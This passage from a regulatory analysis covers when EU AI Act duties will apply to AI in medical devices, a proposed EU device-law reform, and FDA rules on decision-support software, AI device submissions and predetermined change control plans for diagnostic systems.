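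None of these duties applies yet to AI in medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. The date is 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage. A system on the market before its date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and adding a new diagnosis might well count as such a change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

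The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that makers don't have to meet the same requirement twice. It has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems was finished, the one on quality management. No official standard yet translates "sufficiently representative" into a number of cases.

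Medical devices may also leave this part of the Act before 2028. The European Commission proposed a reform of device law on 16 December 2025. According to Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, it would relax the classification of certain devices and end fixed five-year recertification. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the German association of TÜV inspection bodies warned that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members have a commercial interest because they assess such products. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the Parliament would vote on the reform in December.

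If the reform moved devices to the part of the Act's product list that now holds machinery, Articles 10 and 13 would no longer apply to them directly. Device law would still require clinical evidence for the intended purpose, which monitoring after release can add to but not replace. A maker who wants to include an untested diagnosis would therefore need to collect cases of it first, for example in a clinical study.

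### The law in the United States

In the United States, some decision-support software is not legally a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it. The law excludes software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
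- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's 2022 guidance on the last condition recommended describing the underlying data well enough for doctors to judge whether it represents their patients, and flagging missing or unexpected input values. The January 2026 revision is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

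ONE ranks several diseases and could show a doctor the weight and fitness value behind each score, so it might qualify for the exclusion. A language model that can't show the basis for its answer would be less likely to qualify. For excluded software, the hospital may have only the developer's own report to rely on, so the per-diagnosis table matters more.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what makers should submit for AI that counts as a medical device. It recommends subgroup results with confidence intervals and test data that represent the intended patients. FDA guidance isn't binding, but a maker who departs from it should expect questions from the agency.

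Under a separate FDA guidance, final since December 2024, a maker can ask the agency to approve certain future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. A maker could plan to retrain a system as more cases of a listed disease come in, but adding a disease that was missing from the original validation would usually require a new submission.
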